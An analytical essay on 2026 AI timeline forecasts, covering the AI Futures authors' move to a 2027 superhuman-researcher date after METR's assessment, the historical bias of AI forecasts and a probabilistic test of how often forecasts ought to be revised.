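Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI's boost to software research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that company revenue, arguably a better sign of usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. By Todd's figures, the scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

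### From under 4% to the central estimate

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident, because they had added new methods. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, and on 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar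 work before 2028.

They infer from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is about right if progress is now twice as fast in total and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, since 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. The inferred speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

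An event with a 4% probability sometimes happens, but the low number also bears on how far to trust METR's estimate. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. Someone who started at 4% should then move to

0.04 × 10 / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1) ≈ 29%

To accept 1.7 as the central estimate, a forecaster must either find the evidence much stronger than that or stop trusting the model that produced the 4%. METR's own figures were very uncertain, but the authors mostly chose to doubt the model. They listed possible faults but could not say with confidence which had caused the miss.

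Several simpler methods supported the new date. Extending recent growth in the models' research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, gave July or September 2027. Extending the automation levels that Anthropic had reported gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the old model's runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Much of this evidence comes from one company over a short period, so the agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems. If Anthropic's recent acceleration is partly temporary, several of the methods will give dates that are too early for the same reason.

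In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are now overreacting.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Most scored forecasts of AI capability since 2022 have been too low. Superforecasters underestimated it most, experts less, and people who already expected rapid progress least. The forecast of a plateau in June 2025 was also too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver gave AI 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen gave it one to two. By 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish the best systems from superforecasters.

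Other forecasts were too early, including Greenblatt's fast case, the *AI 2027* predictions for SWE-Bench and several public promises by company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled forecasts, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its tally doesn't measure how often forecasters in general are too optimistic. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

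The tendency of these forecasts to be too low is weaker evidence about the future than the number of misses suggests. Nearly all of them cover the same few years, when progress sped up, and that one change made almost every forecast based on the old trend too low. If growth slowed in 2027, most forecasts based on the new, faster trend would be too high. A forecaster who adds a correction for past underestimates is assuming that progress will speed up again.

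Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have been both too low and too high. Forecasters greatly underestimated revenue, and superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion in annual revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 was already too low by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Forecasters overestimated public concern, though most correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects may be worse because forecasters have less good data to extrapolate.

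### When should a forecast change?

Frequent revision is not a fault in itself. If p is a forecaster's probability for an event and p′ the revised one, good updating requires that the expected value of p′ equal p. Otherwise the forecaster could have made part of the revision already. It follows that

expected value of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − expected value of p′(1 − p′)

Once the outcome is known, p′ is 0 or 1 and the last term disappears. Over the life of a question, the squared changes should therefore add up to p(1 − p) on average, where p is the starting probability. A forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected total of 0.25. Each move between 30% and 50% adds 0.04, so a forecaster who makes more than six such moves is probably reacting to noise.

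By this standard, Kokotajlo's forecasts are less erratic than his changing dates suggest, because a median can move by years while the probability for a fixed date changes modestly. In January 2026 his median was December 2030, so he gave AGI by then a 50% chance. If he had put that chance at 65% in April 2025, and then at 60% in April 2026 and 85% in November, the squared changes between the four figures would add up to about 0.1. That is less than half of the 0.23 expected for someone who starts at 65%.

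Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier five times, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, the chance of five earlier ones in a row would be about 3%, so he probably reacted too little to each piece of news. AI researchers may have done the same, since PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes a survey whose median date was 13 years earlier than in 2022. Since April 2025, Lifland's revisions have gone both ways, which is a better sign.

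Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid internal progress, so he asks what people had expected METR to find. Anyone who expected METR to confirm those accounts should have revised their dates months earlier. A sizeable revision was still reasonable, though, because METR's staff could see internal data that outsiders couldn't, and companies have an interest in exaggerating.

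The AI Futures model constrained its authors' beliefs less than its detail suggests. It allowed them to move their predicted dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and when it gave a low probability to what METR reported, they accepted the report and looked for faults in the model. They were right to do so if METR's estimate is sound, but this means the model was not the main source of their confidence. The November forecast is easier to test than earlier ones because its date is so close. If human researchers are still essential at the leading companies at the end of 2027, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, the authors will have been wrong about the outcome they considered most likely.
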